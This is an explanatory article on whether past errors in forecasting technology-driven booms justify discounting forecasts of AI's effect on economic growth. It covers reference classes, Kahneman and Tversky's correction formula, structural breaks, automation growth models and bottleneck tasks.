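# Arguments that past forecasting errors are a poor guide to AI's economic impact

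## Why do past forecasting errors lead people to discount AI growth forecasts?

Economists and technologists disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth. The lowest published forecasts imply an effect too small to notice in any one year, and the highest imply economies that double in size every two or three years. A common reason for siding with the low forecasts is that the great booms people expected from earlier technologies arrived late or fell short. According to this discounting argument, forecasts about AI should be lowered or pushed back too. Its critics accept most of the history but deny that it applies, because they think AI differs from steam, electricity and computers in ways that matter for growth.

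### Some economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation. GDP can grow just because more people work, so economists interested in living standards look at labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. In an interview excerpted in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle gives the example of a construction worker, who gets more done with a digger than with a shovel.

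The digger is capital, though, so its contribution is excluded from growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of extra labour and capital. TFP growth reflects better methods, better organisation and new ideas. The same assumptions give a lower figure for TFP growth than for labour productivity growth, so forecasts of the two can't be compared directly. In 2024, for example, OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, which they translated into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

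Most of the historical comparisons concern general-purpose technologies. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that steam power had uses across the economy, whereas a better bread oven helps only bakers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) list three characteristics of such a technology: it spreads widely, it prompts further innovations, and its core technology keeps improving. In their view, AI appears to have all three.

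In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and a base rate is how often some outcome occurred in that set. Suppose a builder promises to finish an extension by June, but nine of the builder's last ten extensions ran late. Those ten jobs are the reference class, and the base rate of running late is nine in ten, so a sensible client would plan for the work to finish after June.

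### How far apart the forecasts are

Tom Cunningham's compendium of published estimates, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), shows that most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect between 3 and 30. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is just below the economists' range, at about 0.07 points of total factor productivity growth a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates 0.15 points. Goldman Sachs, at the upper end of the range, projects 1.5 points of labour productivity growth a year for a decade once businesses have widely adopted AI.

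The division between economists and insiders has exceptions. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, both economists, obtain growth of about 18 percent a year in a scenario where machines can do all human work within 20 years. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, yields 30 percent annual growth in world output by 2035 under its default settings. Both figures are total growth rates, not additions to the usual rate, and both depend on the modellers' assumptions about automation. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not predict 30 percent growth for the United States over the next ten years.

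Some insiders are less reserved, and *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of their statements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, economists who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

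Much of the disagreement comes from inputs rather than method. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Acemoglu's figure and one ten times larger, from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, come from the same formula. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, runs a single model under "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" assumptions about AI instead of picking one set of inputs. Without AI, American GDP would reach $33.56 trillion at the start of 2030, according to figures reported in Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026). It would be 1.6, 8.3 and 32 percent higher in the three scenarios, respectively.

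Percentage points of growth add up to more than they seem to because they compound. For example, a person's income might be $50,000 and grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

| Extra growth from AI, in points a year | Income after ten years | Gain over the path without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,900 | none |
| 0.1 | $61,500 | 1% |
| 1 | $67,200 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $70,500 | 16% |
| 3 | $81,400 | 34% |
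| 10 | $155,300 | 155% |
| 30 | $803,000 | 1,217% |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes people about a tenth richer after a decade than they would otherwise be. That is a large effect for a single technology, but well within the range AI enthusiasts consider pessimistic. Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how large the economy will become, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7 percent a year, while one that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They bet that most people who start with the size of the economy will settle on lower growth rates than people who guess a rate directly.

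### The discounting argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Earlier forecasts of technology-driven booms missed in a systematic way: they promised too much, or promised it too soon.
2. People make forecasts of AI-driven growth in a similar way, about a similar thing.
3. Therefore anyone who uses AI growth forecasts should correct them in the same direction, downwards or into the future.

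Premise 1 depends on the word "systematic". If forecasters had undershot as often as they overshot, the record would justify more uncertainty about AI but not a lower central estimate. Showing that a forecast was wrong also requires both an actual prediction and an outcome to compare it with, and people who use the argument tend to document the outcomes much better than the predictions. They describe how slowly steam or computing produced economic gains and largely assume that contemporaries expected better. Kishtainy provides some of the missing evidence about expectations in general terms, noting that railroads, steam-powered machinery and information technology aroused hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI.

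Computing is the favourite example. The growth theorist Robert Solow once remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox. The productivity gains did come in the 1990s, but Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, points out that the boom from information technology faded early, after perhaps ten years. Writers on AI tend to skip this second disappointment. Krugman concedes that it is somewhat odd to look to history for guidance on a radical innovation, which by definition has never happened before, but does so because many radical technologies have been introduced over the past two centuries.

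Premise 2 contains two claims, one about the forecasters and one about the technology. On the first, Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy, and they mention motivated reasoning as another possibility. If earlier enthusiasts made the same mistakes, their record is evidence about today's enthusiasts. The second claim is that AI belongs in a reference class with steam, electricity and computing. Economists assert this, at least implicitly, when they call AI a general-purpose technology.

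Some forecasts already assume that AI will resemble earlier technologies. One of Aghion and Bunel's two methods supposes that AI will raise annual productivity growth as much as an earlier wave did, which means 1.3 extra points if AI matches electricity in 1920s Europe and 0.8 if it matches digital technology in the United States around 2000. Goldman Sachs describes its 1.5 points as roughly the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Past forecasting errors give little reason to discount these estimates, because they start from what earlier technologies delivered rather than what was promised. The argument for discounting applies mainly to forecasts that infer growth of 10 or 30 percent from what AI can do or will soon be able to do.

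### Smaller, or later?

The conclusion runs together two corrections that have different consequences. A sceptic can discount the size of an effect or its date.

For example, the accounting firm PwC forecast that AI would raise North American GDP by 15 percent by 2030. One sceptic might expect a gain of 5 percent by 2030 and nothing more after that. Another might expect the full 15 percent, but not until 2045, with a third of it arriving by 2030. Nobody could tell from the 2030 statistics which sceptic was right, but by 2045 the economy would be almost 10 percent larger if it was the second.

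*The AI future judging by the past*, a note from the Canadian bank CIBC, doubts the timing of PwC's forecast. Reaching 15 percent by 2030 would mean adding about 2 points to annual growth, roughly doubling the trend. AI would have to take effect much more quickly than computers or the internet did. When Solow made his remark, firms were buying their first desktop computers, and they did not connect them to the internet until the mid-1990s. Virtual meetings became widespread only long after that. The bank's economists are sceptical of PwC's figure because of these lags, but their reasoning does not imply that the eventual gain will be small.

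Kishtainy, writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, combines the two corrections in an unusual way, discounting the size of AI's effect but remaining comparatively hopeful about its timing. Kishtainy argues that economics and history should make people "wary of extreme predictions" and that AI may not yield the spectacular growth some enthusiasts project. But information technology raised productivity faster than steam had, and if that experience is any guide, AI's effects will appear sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies did.

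Coyle has made the argument from history more than once. In a column for Project Syndicate, Coyle (2024) notes that even the Industrial Revolution is hard to find in the growth figures. Steam power and railways changed daily life at work and at home, but economists struggle to quantify their contribution to GDP. The printing press is her more extreme example. Cheap Bibles in local languages weakened the monasteries' control over religious texts and fuelled the rise of Protestantism, a series of brutal wars followed, and literacy and scientific inquiry spread. The modern world is hard to imagine without the printing press, but no economist can easily trace economic growth back to it. Coyle infers that "we should temper our expectations" about AI's economic impact for the foreseeable future. She expects the AI industry itself to grow rapidly but sees little reason to expect a significant lift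 to GDP growth in the short or medium term, and she thinks the social and political upheaval could well eclipse the direct economic effect.

A year later, in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Coyle put more of the blame on measurement. Steam and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics, and even then the measured gains in income were surprisingly modest, but it would be absurd to conclude that they changed little. GDP is at best a lagging indicator of such change. Coyle also allows that AI investment could boost growth as in the late 1990s, when digital technology nearly doubled American productivity growth to 2.5 percent. Her discount therefore applies to measured growth over the next decade or so, and quoting her to show that AI will not matter misreads her.

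Other economists who think very highly of AI expect a similar delay. Charles Jones calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to the summary of his 2026 article in the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports a survey in which economists predicted significant progress in AI but no major departure from the main economic trends, with historical time lags among the explanations. These writers support lowering growth forecasts but leave the amount to judgement, and none offers a rule that would, for example, correct a forecast of 10 percent growth to 4 percent.

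### Where the four objections strike

Critics of the discounting argument raise four objections, all to premise 2 and specifically to its claim that AI is similar to the technologies in the historical record. They mostly don't dispute the record itself, and they say much less about whether forecasters have improved their habits.

The first objection is that AI automates thinking, whereas earlier machines took over only physical work and fixed routines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. On this view, steam engines and desktop computers are the wrong comparisons for AI.

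The second argument is that AI automates invention. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) observe that the light bulb raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated, and contrast it with technologies whose effects on growth last longer. If AI makes further inventions easier to find, a reference class made up mostly of technologies like the light bulb will understate AI's effect on growth.

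The third objection, which concerns only timing, is that AI spreads over digital networks that already exist. In CIBC's account, firms spent years acquiring desktop computers and then years connecting them. A company that adopts AI today already has the computers and the connections, so the old delays need not recur.

The last objection is that AI may change the roughly stable rate at which economies grow over long periods. Income per person in the richest economies has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900, even as electric power, computers and the internet spread. The record of those technologies therefore cannot show what a change in the long-run rate would look like, so Erdil and Besiroglu use the Industrial Revolution, when global growth sped up, as their precedent.

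## When does a past record stop being a guide to the future?

All four objections depend on the claim that a record of past cases helps a forecaster only while new cases resemble the old ones. The claim is true, but it is easy to misuse as a reason to dismiss a relevant record, because almost every new venture looks special to the people involved in it. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s. Econometricians, the economists who specialise in statistical methods, have studied the opposite mistake of continuing to trust old data after the economy has changed.

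### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members privately estimated how long the rest of the work would take, and their guesses centred on two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight years, and nobody used it. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman attributes the accuracy of Fox's forecast from similar teams to luck, but still thinks that forecasts based on similar cases give a rough idea of the right answer if the forecaster chooses the cases well.

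The team had taken an inside view, reasoning from its own plan and progress. Fox's answer about other teams was an outside view, a forecast from the results of similar cases. The inside view tends to be optimistic, partly because people misjudge how small risks add up. If a building project faces ten possible disruptions, each with a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 35 percent. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers also tend to treat their problems as unique, and so neglect statistics from the past.

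Economists who discount AI forecasts mostly leave the amount to judgement. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a formula for it, though they had not tested it systematically:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (original forecast − class average)

The class average is the average outcome in the reference class, and r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, normally between 0 and 1. An editor might expect a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. If r is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800. If r were 0, the editor's opinion would not help predict sales, and the best forecast for every book would be 4,000.

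The formula works the same way for AI. According to Syverson (2026), a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, earlier general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. If the class average is 1.25 points and an enthusiast expects AI to add 10 points, the corrected forecast is 6.5 points when r is 0.6 and 3 points when r is 0.2. The formula also raises low forecasts, so a sceptic's 0.1 points becomes 0.6 or 1.0 for the same values of r. Estimating r requires records of both numerical predictions and outcomes, and writers have documented the predictions badly for technology booms.

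Even if past forecasters' errors balanced out overall, their highest forecasts would tend to be too high and their lowest too low, because when forecasts are unreliable, the extreme ones are extreme partly by chance. A balanced record can therefore be a reason to lower a forecast of 10 points.

A forecaster who follows the formula will almost never predict an outcome outside the range of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will mistake many ordinary ones for exceptions. That is a good answer for a publisher, who makes hundreds of forecasts and can tolerate missing an occasional bestseller. It is weaker when missing a single exception would do more harm than all the false alarms.

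### Choosing the reference class

The outside view has worked best where there are many similar cases. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that rail projects cost 45 percent more than forecast on average and attracted only about half the expected passengers. Cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. In 2004 the British government began using the results of earlier projects to correct such forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had several hundred forecasts to work from, whereas there have been only a handful of general-purpose technologies.

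A reference class should be broad enough to provide useful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and these aims conflict. A publisher could compare a new novel with all hardback novels, with books on the same topic or with the author's earlier books, and would get a different forecast each time. This is known as the reference class problem, and it arises because every case belongs to many classes and the data alone can't determine which one to use.

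Forecasts of AI's economic impact depend heavily on which past cases AI is compared with. Syverson's range of 1 to 1.5 points comes from technologies that did produce a boom. Adding technologies that were expected to transform the economy but never did would lower the average. Comparing AI with the largest economic changes in history, including the Industrial Revolution, would make a big effect look more likely.

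Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that forecasts from precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky went further, describing many prediction problems as essentially unique, with little or no relevant record. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. Both are forecasts about technology, so the psychologists who developed the outside view give some support to the claim that AI has no proper reference class.

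Kahneman and Tversky suggested that although development projects in different industries may be too dissimilar to compare by cost, a forecaster can still compare them by cost overrun, because planners make similar mistakes whatever they are developing. The discounting argument similarly compares forecasts of technology booms rather than the technologies themselves. Earlier enthusiasts presumably had reasons to think their technology was special too, so critics of this version would need to show both that AI differs from steam and that today's reasons for thinking AI is special are better.

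### After a structural break

A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, after which relations estimated on earlier data no longer hold. The best-known explanation of why this happens, given by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that a relation can depend on the policy in place when it was observed. For example, high inflation had often gone with low unemployment, which suggested that a government could raise employment by tolerating inflation. But once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they would build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear.

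In economics, the Lucas critique is that patterns in past data may break down when policy changes. Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that stay the same when policy changes, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology. The critique was about policy, so applying it to AI is an analogy. The remedy works poorly for AI, because AI would change the available technology itself.

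Michael Clements and David Hendry have worked out which breaks do the most damage to forecasts. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, use a model that, with a single explanatory variable, comes down to this:

growth = m + b × (x − average of x) + random error

Here m is the long-run mean of growth, x is a variable that affects growth, and b is the size of its effect. If b changes, forecasts become less accurate, but the errors still average zero. If m rises from 2 to 4 percent, forecasts will be 2 percentage points too low on average until the forecaster revises their estimate of m, even if the model described the past perfectly. A model that leaves out some variables doesn't have this problem as long as the process that generates growth doesn't change.

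A long run of errors in one direction does not prove wishful thinking. American productivity growth fell in the early 1970s, and anyone who kept extrapolating the earlier rate would have repeatedly overestimated growth, even if they were not excited about technology.

Castle and colleagues tested these ideas on Britain's recession after 2008. They estimated a standard model of output growth, inflation and interest rates on data up to 2007 and used it to forecast about the next three years. It overestimated annual growth by 1.2 percentage points on average. When they kept the same coefficients but started each forecast from the latest observed growth rate instead of the old mean, the average error almost vanished. A break can also ruin some forecasts without affecting others. Castle and colleagues could forecast unemployment well throughout the recession with models estimated on data going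 back to 1865.

Corrections like this work only after the break has happened. Forecasting a break is much harder, because it must be predictable and the relevant information must exist and be available in time. The forecaster also needs a model that already includes this information, a practical way to select that model, and results accurate enough to be useful. Anyone forecasting an AI-driven break in growth before it appears in the data must meet all of these conditions.

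### Does one decade's growth predict the next?

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, tried to explain why excitement about AI coincided with weak productivity figures. As part of this work, they examined whether a slow decade is a sign that the next will be slow. They took American data from 1948 to 2016 and compared average labour productivity growth over ten years with the average over the ten years before. Their estimates give this line:

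next decade's growth = 1.95 + 0.086 × last decade's growth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that labor productivity growth in one decade accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in growth in the next. Their regression line predicts 2.0 percent growth after a decade of 1 percent growth, and 2.2 percent after a decade of 3 percent growth. They found similar results for total factor productivity and concluded that past stagnation does not justify pessimism about the future.

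The regression has 50 observations, but they provide less evidence than 50 independent observations would, because they come from overlapping ten-year windows in a period with only six full decades. The standard error is twice the coefficient, so the data are compatible with either no link or a moderate link between one decade and the next.

The regression also contains no forecasts, so it is evidence about whether growth persists rather than whether people who predict technology booms tend to be wrong. It weakens the argument that AI will disappoint because productivity growth was slow in the 2010s, but that argument is different from discounting forecasts because past ones were wrong. The regression also does not make 10 percent growth any more likely, since it predicts about 2 percent whatever came before. If anything, it supports discounting, because when growth is hard to predict, r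 in Kahneman and Tversky's formula is low and the corrected forecast lies closer to the average.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rejected extrapolation and looked at particular technologies instead. They calculated, for example, that self-driving vehicles could reduce the number of Americans employed as drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million without reducing output. That would raise labour productivity by 1.7 percent, or about 0.17 percentage points a year if it took a decade. This is an inside view, and such estimates are prone to overlooking delays.

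### The typical case and the tail

Suppose an economist thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the economy will grow by 2 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it will grow by 10 percent. The mean forecast is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8 percent. The median is 2 percent, because that outcome has more than half of the probability.

A long record of growth near 2 percent is good evidence for the median forecast. It is much weaker evidence about unlikely, extreme outcomes, because it contains no examples of them. Suppose two economists accept the same data and both expect growth of either 2 percent or 10 percent. One could put the chance of 10 percent growth at 1 percent, which gives a mean of 2.1 percent, while the other could put it at 30 percent, which gives a mean of 4.4 percent. If surveyed for their median forecasts, both would answer 2 percent and appear to agree.

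The gap between the median and the mean also grows over longer periods. With the original 90 percent chance of 2 percent annual growth and 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth, expected income after ten years is 36 percent higher than today, compared with 22 percent if growth is certain to be 2 percent. After 30 years it is 3.4 times today's level instead of 1.8 times, and more than half of that expected income comes from the unlikely case. Cutting a growth forecast from 10 percent to 2 percent can therefore give the right median but greatly understate the mean.

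Past data are some evidence against extremely high growth, since every further decade of ordinary growth makes it harder to believe that extraordinary growth is common. But this reasoning assumes that 10 percent growth was possible in those decades, and people who expect it from AI usually think it wasn't.

### A base rate for "this time is different"

Forecasters can estimate the chance that the past record no longer applies by counting how often earlier claims that a new technology had made the old record irrelevant turned out to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 out of 10 such claims were true. The base rate is then 20 percent. With so few cases, a forecaster might prefer Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the successes and two to the total, giving 3/12, or 25 percent. The rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before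 looking at the cases. Even if none of the ten claims had been true, it would give 1/12, or about 8 percent.

The base rate is only a starting point. If the evidence about AI is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, it triples the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, raising the probability from the base rate of 25 percent to 50 percent. If the evidence is no better than what earlier enthusiasts could offer, the probability should stay at 25 percent.

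AI could be different without producing growth of 10 percent. If there is a 25 percent chance that AI is different, and a 40 percent chance of such growth if it is, the overall chance of such growth is 10 percent, as in the earlier example. The reference class problem applies here too, because someone has to decide which claims to count and what would have made each one true. Even so, a forecaster who uses this method has to say how much stronger the case for AI is than the earlier cases were.

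### Does the objection also undermine high forecasts?

Anyone who rejects the historical record as a reason to lower a forecast can't then use it to support one. This is a problem for people who expect very fast growth, because they also rely on history. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Models that produce growth rates of 10 or 30 percent need values for how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and economists estimate these from past data.

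Forecasts that extrapolate acceleration have failed too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount how the American historian Henry Adams derived a general law of accelerating progress from the rate at which coal output doubled. In 1909, Adams expected the curve of progress to turn into "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Forecasts that growth will level off can also fail. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to stabilise at around 72 percent, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 percent of Americans were using the internet.

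The British recession forecasts suggest a partial defence of the high forecasts. Castle and colleagues discarded the old mean but kept the coefficients, and their forecasts improved. Similarly, someone can consistently argue that AI will change the long-run growth rate while other historical relations continue to hold, but they have to explain which relations will survive and why. It is especially doubtful that past estimates of how easily machines can replace workers will hold, because they come from a period when machines could do far fewer kinds of work.

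Setting the past record aside also widens the range of possible outcomes, because a structural break could make growth faster or slower than before. Forecasters who predict 10 percent growth therefore still have to justify that figure.

### Who carries the burden of proof?

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think the dispute over AI's future is much more about how people view history and technological change than about the technology itself. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from a looser group of sceptics. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that one that improves faster always follows, so overall progress stays exponential.

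Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have more to prove. The transformationalists must argue that intelligence can exist outside a living body and that people could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini think takes something closer to faith than to science.

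This argument is strong against Kurzweil but weaker against forecasts of economic growth. Output statistics would include what machines produce whether or not philosophers agreed that the machines were intelligent. Ten years of 10 percent annual growth would transform an economy, and that would not require progress to accelerate forever. People who say that AI breaks with the past are not assuming that the historical process stays the same, but they do have to explain the break and give reasons to expect it.

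Fisher and Severini concede that the weaker, probabilistic version of the transformationalist case may be defensible. They also criticise Modis for treating S-shaped curves as natural laws, and say these curves need as much scrutiny as exponential ones. In their own scheme, growth stays steady only if new ideas keep pace with new obstacles, which is also an assumption about the future. Someone who predicts 10 percent growth as the most likely outcome carries the heavier burden of proof, because most of the record is evidence against it. But a forecaster who gives such growth a 10 percent chance has much less to prove, and a sceptic who puts the chance near zero has to explain what in the record rules it out.

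## Is automating thinking different from earlier automation?

The first objection is that AI departs from the historical pattern of growth because it automates thinking. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones expects modest effects in the medium term but accepts that there is a case for "this time is different". The journal version, which 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*, argues that earlier technologies made human intelligence more valuable because they replaced people only in physical work or a few narrow mental tasks. A machine able to do any mental task would instead compete with human intelligence.

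The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest.
2. Production therefore still needed people, and since investment cannot produce more people, labour limited growth.
3. AI that does most thinking is software running on chips, so firms can add workers by buying computers.
4. Therefore the limit disappears, and growth can rise far above past rates.

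Standard growth models already include the first two premises. Most of the dispute is about the third premise and whether "most thinking" is enough to support the conclusion.

### When machines can build machines

A bakery with one baker gains a lot from its first oven and almost nothing from its tenth, because the baker has no time to fill it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In a common textbook model of an economy, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, so doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent.

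Suppose each unit of capital initially yields half a unit of output a year, the country invests a quarter of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out annually. Capital grows by 7.5 percent in the first year and output by 2.5 percent. But growth then slows, because the cost of replacing worn-out capital rises in proportion to the amount of capital, while output rises more slowly. Without better technology, output never gets more than 58 percent above its starting level.

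If machines can do all the work, the model becomes simpler:

output = B × K

growth rate = s × B − depreciation

Here B is the yearly output of one unit of capital and s is the share of output that the country invests. With the same numbers as before, growth is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7.5 percent a year. Growth doesn't slow, because doubling capital now doubles output. After 30 years this economy is almost nine times its original size, while the economy that needs workers is still below its ceiling.

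In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the main growth models and find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. Growth would also accelerate from year to year if technology kept increasing the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. They add that robots need not become cheaper for this to happen. Once machines that can do all work can be built at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

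The model alone does not determine how fast the economy would grow. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require a B of 1.4 with the other numbers unchanged. Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* uses 0.5 as its example, meaning the economy's capital is worth two years of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a much higher estimate, using American data on what each industry buys from the others. It concludes that a fully automated economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries that machines need to reproduce themselves.

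Trammell and Korinek also consider whether falling saving or scarce natural resources could stop the process. People could save less as they grew richer, but under the usual assumptions about how households plan, the high return on capital keeps saving from falling fast enough to stop it. Natural resources are a more serious limit, since nobody can build more land. If they account for a constant 5 percent of income, slightly more than they do now, technological progress of 1 percent a year would produce long-run growth of 20 percent in a fully automated economy, compared with 1.5 percent today. If resources are harder to replace than this assumes, their share of income will keep rising and they will eventually limit growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this in the foreseeable future, partly because the sunlight reaching the earth carries more than 5,000 times the energy humanity uses.

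Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat AI systems as workers that firms can build, and calculate how cheap those workers would have to be. In their model, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of running software that can match a human worker from the price of computing and a guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. They arrive at $15,000, which would require the economy to invest about 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have often done. The result is very sensitive to the guess about the brain. If software needed ten times as much computation to match a worker, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The estimate also covers only computing and electricity, but physical jobs such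 as bricklaying would require a robot body too. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even.

Growth may not rise smoothly as automation advances. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, describes a model by Korinek and Suh in which output grows rapidly only once automation passes a threshold and labour stops being scarce. If full automation takes five years, output then doubles every four years. An economy could therefore have ordinary growth figures shortly before such a boom.

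### Acemoglu's formula

Daron Acemoglu works from the tasks that AI can do now or soon, and Acemoglu (2024) argues that neither economic theory nor the data support the exuberant forecasts. The calculation behind this view is simple. If a task accounts for 10 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 30 percent, the economy saves 3 percent of GDP and can use those resources for something else. Acemoglu estimates the total saving by multiplying four numbers, and Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. The MIT Stone Center lists both sets:

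| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The tenfold difference comes from three inputs that the formula multiplies together. Aghion and Bunel's first input is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice his and their third is 1.5 times his. Both sets date from 2024, and AI can do far more now, so the lower set is probably more outdated. Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula as an approximation. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and TFP rises by 13.4 percent in six years.

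Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI affected every task, every use were profitable and costs fell to zero, the gain would be 53.5 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year for a decade. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out machines that build more machines. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but omits the most important channels, including research. The objection is fair if someone uses the result to rule out explosive growth. But the calculation is a reasonable way to estimate what a limited technology might add in ten years, and for that purpose the argument should be about the inputs.

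### Bottleneck tasks

There is a wide range between Acemoglu's few percent of tasks and full automation, in which machines do most of the work but not all of it. Bottleneck tasks, which are hard to automate or replace, matter most in this range because they limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

Its importance depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as engines and car bodies do. Every task is essential if the elasticity is below one, but the economy can do without any single task if it is above one.

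Suppose that output requires two equally important tasks, with one worker on each and an elasticity of 0.5. If x and y are the amounts of the two tasks, then

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

At the start, x, y and output are all 1. If AI makes the first task free and unlimited, 1/x falls to zero and output doubles to 2. If the worker who used to do the first task joins the other, y rises to 2 and output reaches 4. Output then stops rising, even though AI does half of all work for free, because two people can do only so much of the second task.

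Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general formula for the case where workers stay put. If tasks that account for a share c of GDP become free, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. They put cognitive work that AI could do at about a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise output by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 238 percent if σ is 0.75. These gains would be larger if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, as in the two-worker example, though an accountant may not make a good electrician.

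Some of the disagreement between economists and AI insiders is about the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its model, GATE, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, while 30 percent growth requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. At that value, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 87 percent from free cognitive work instead of 19 percent.

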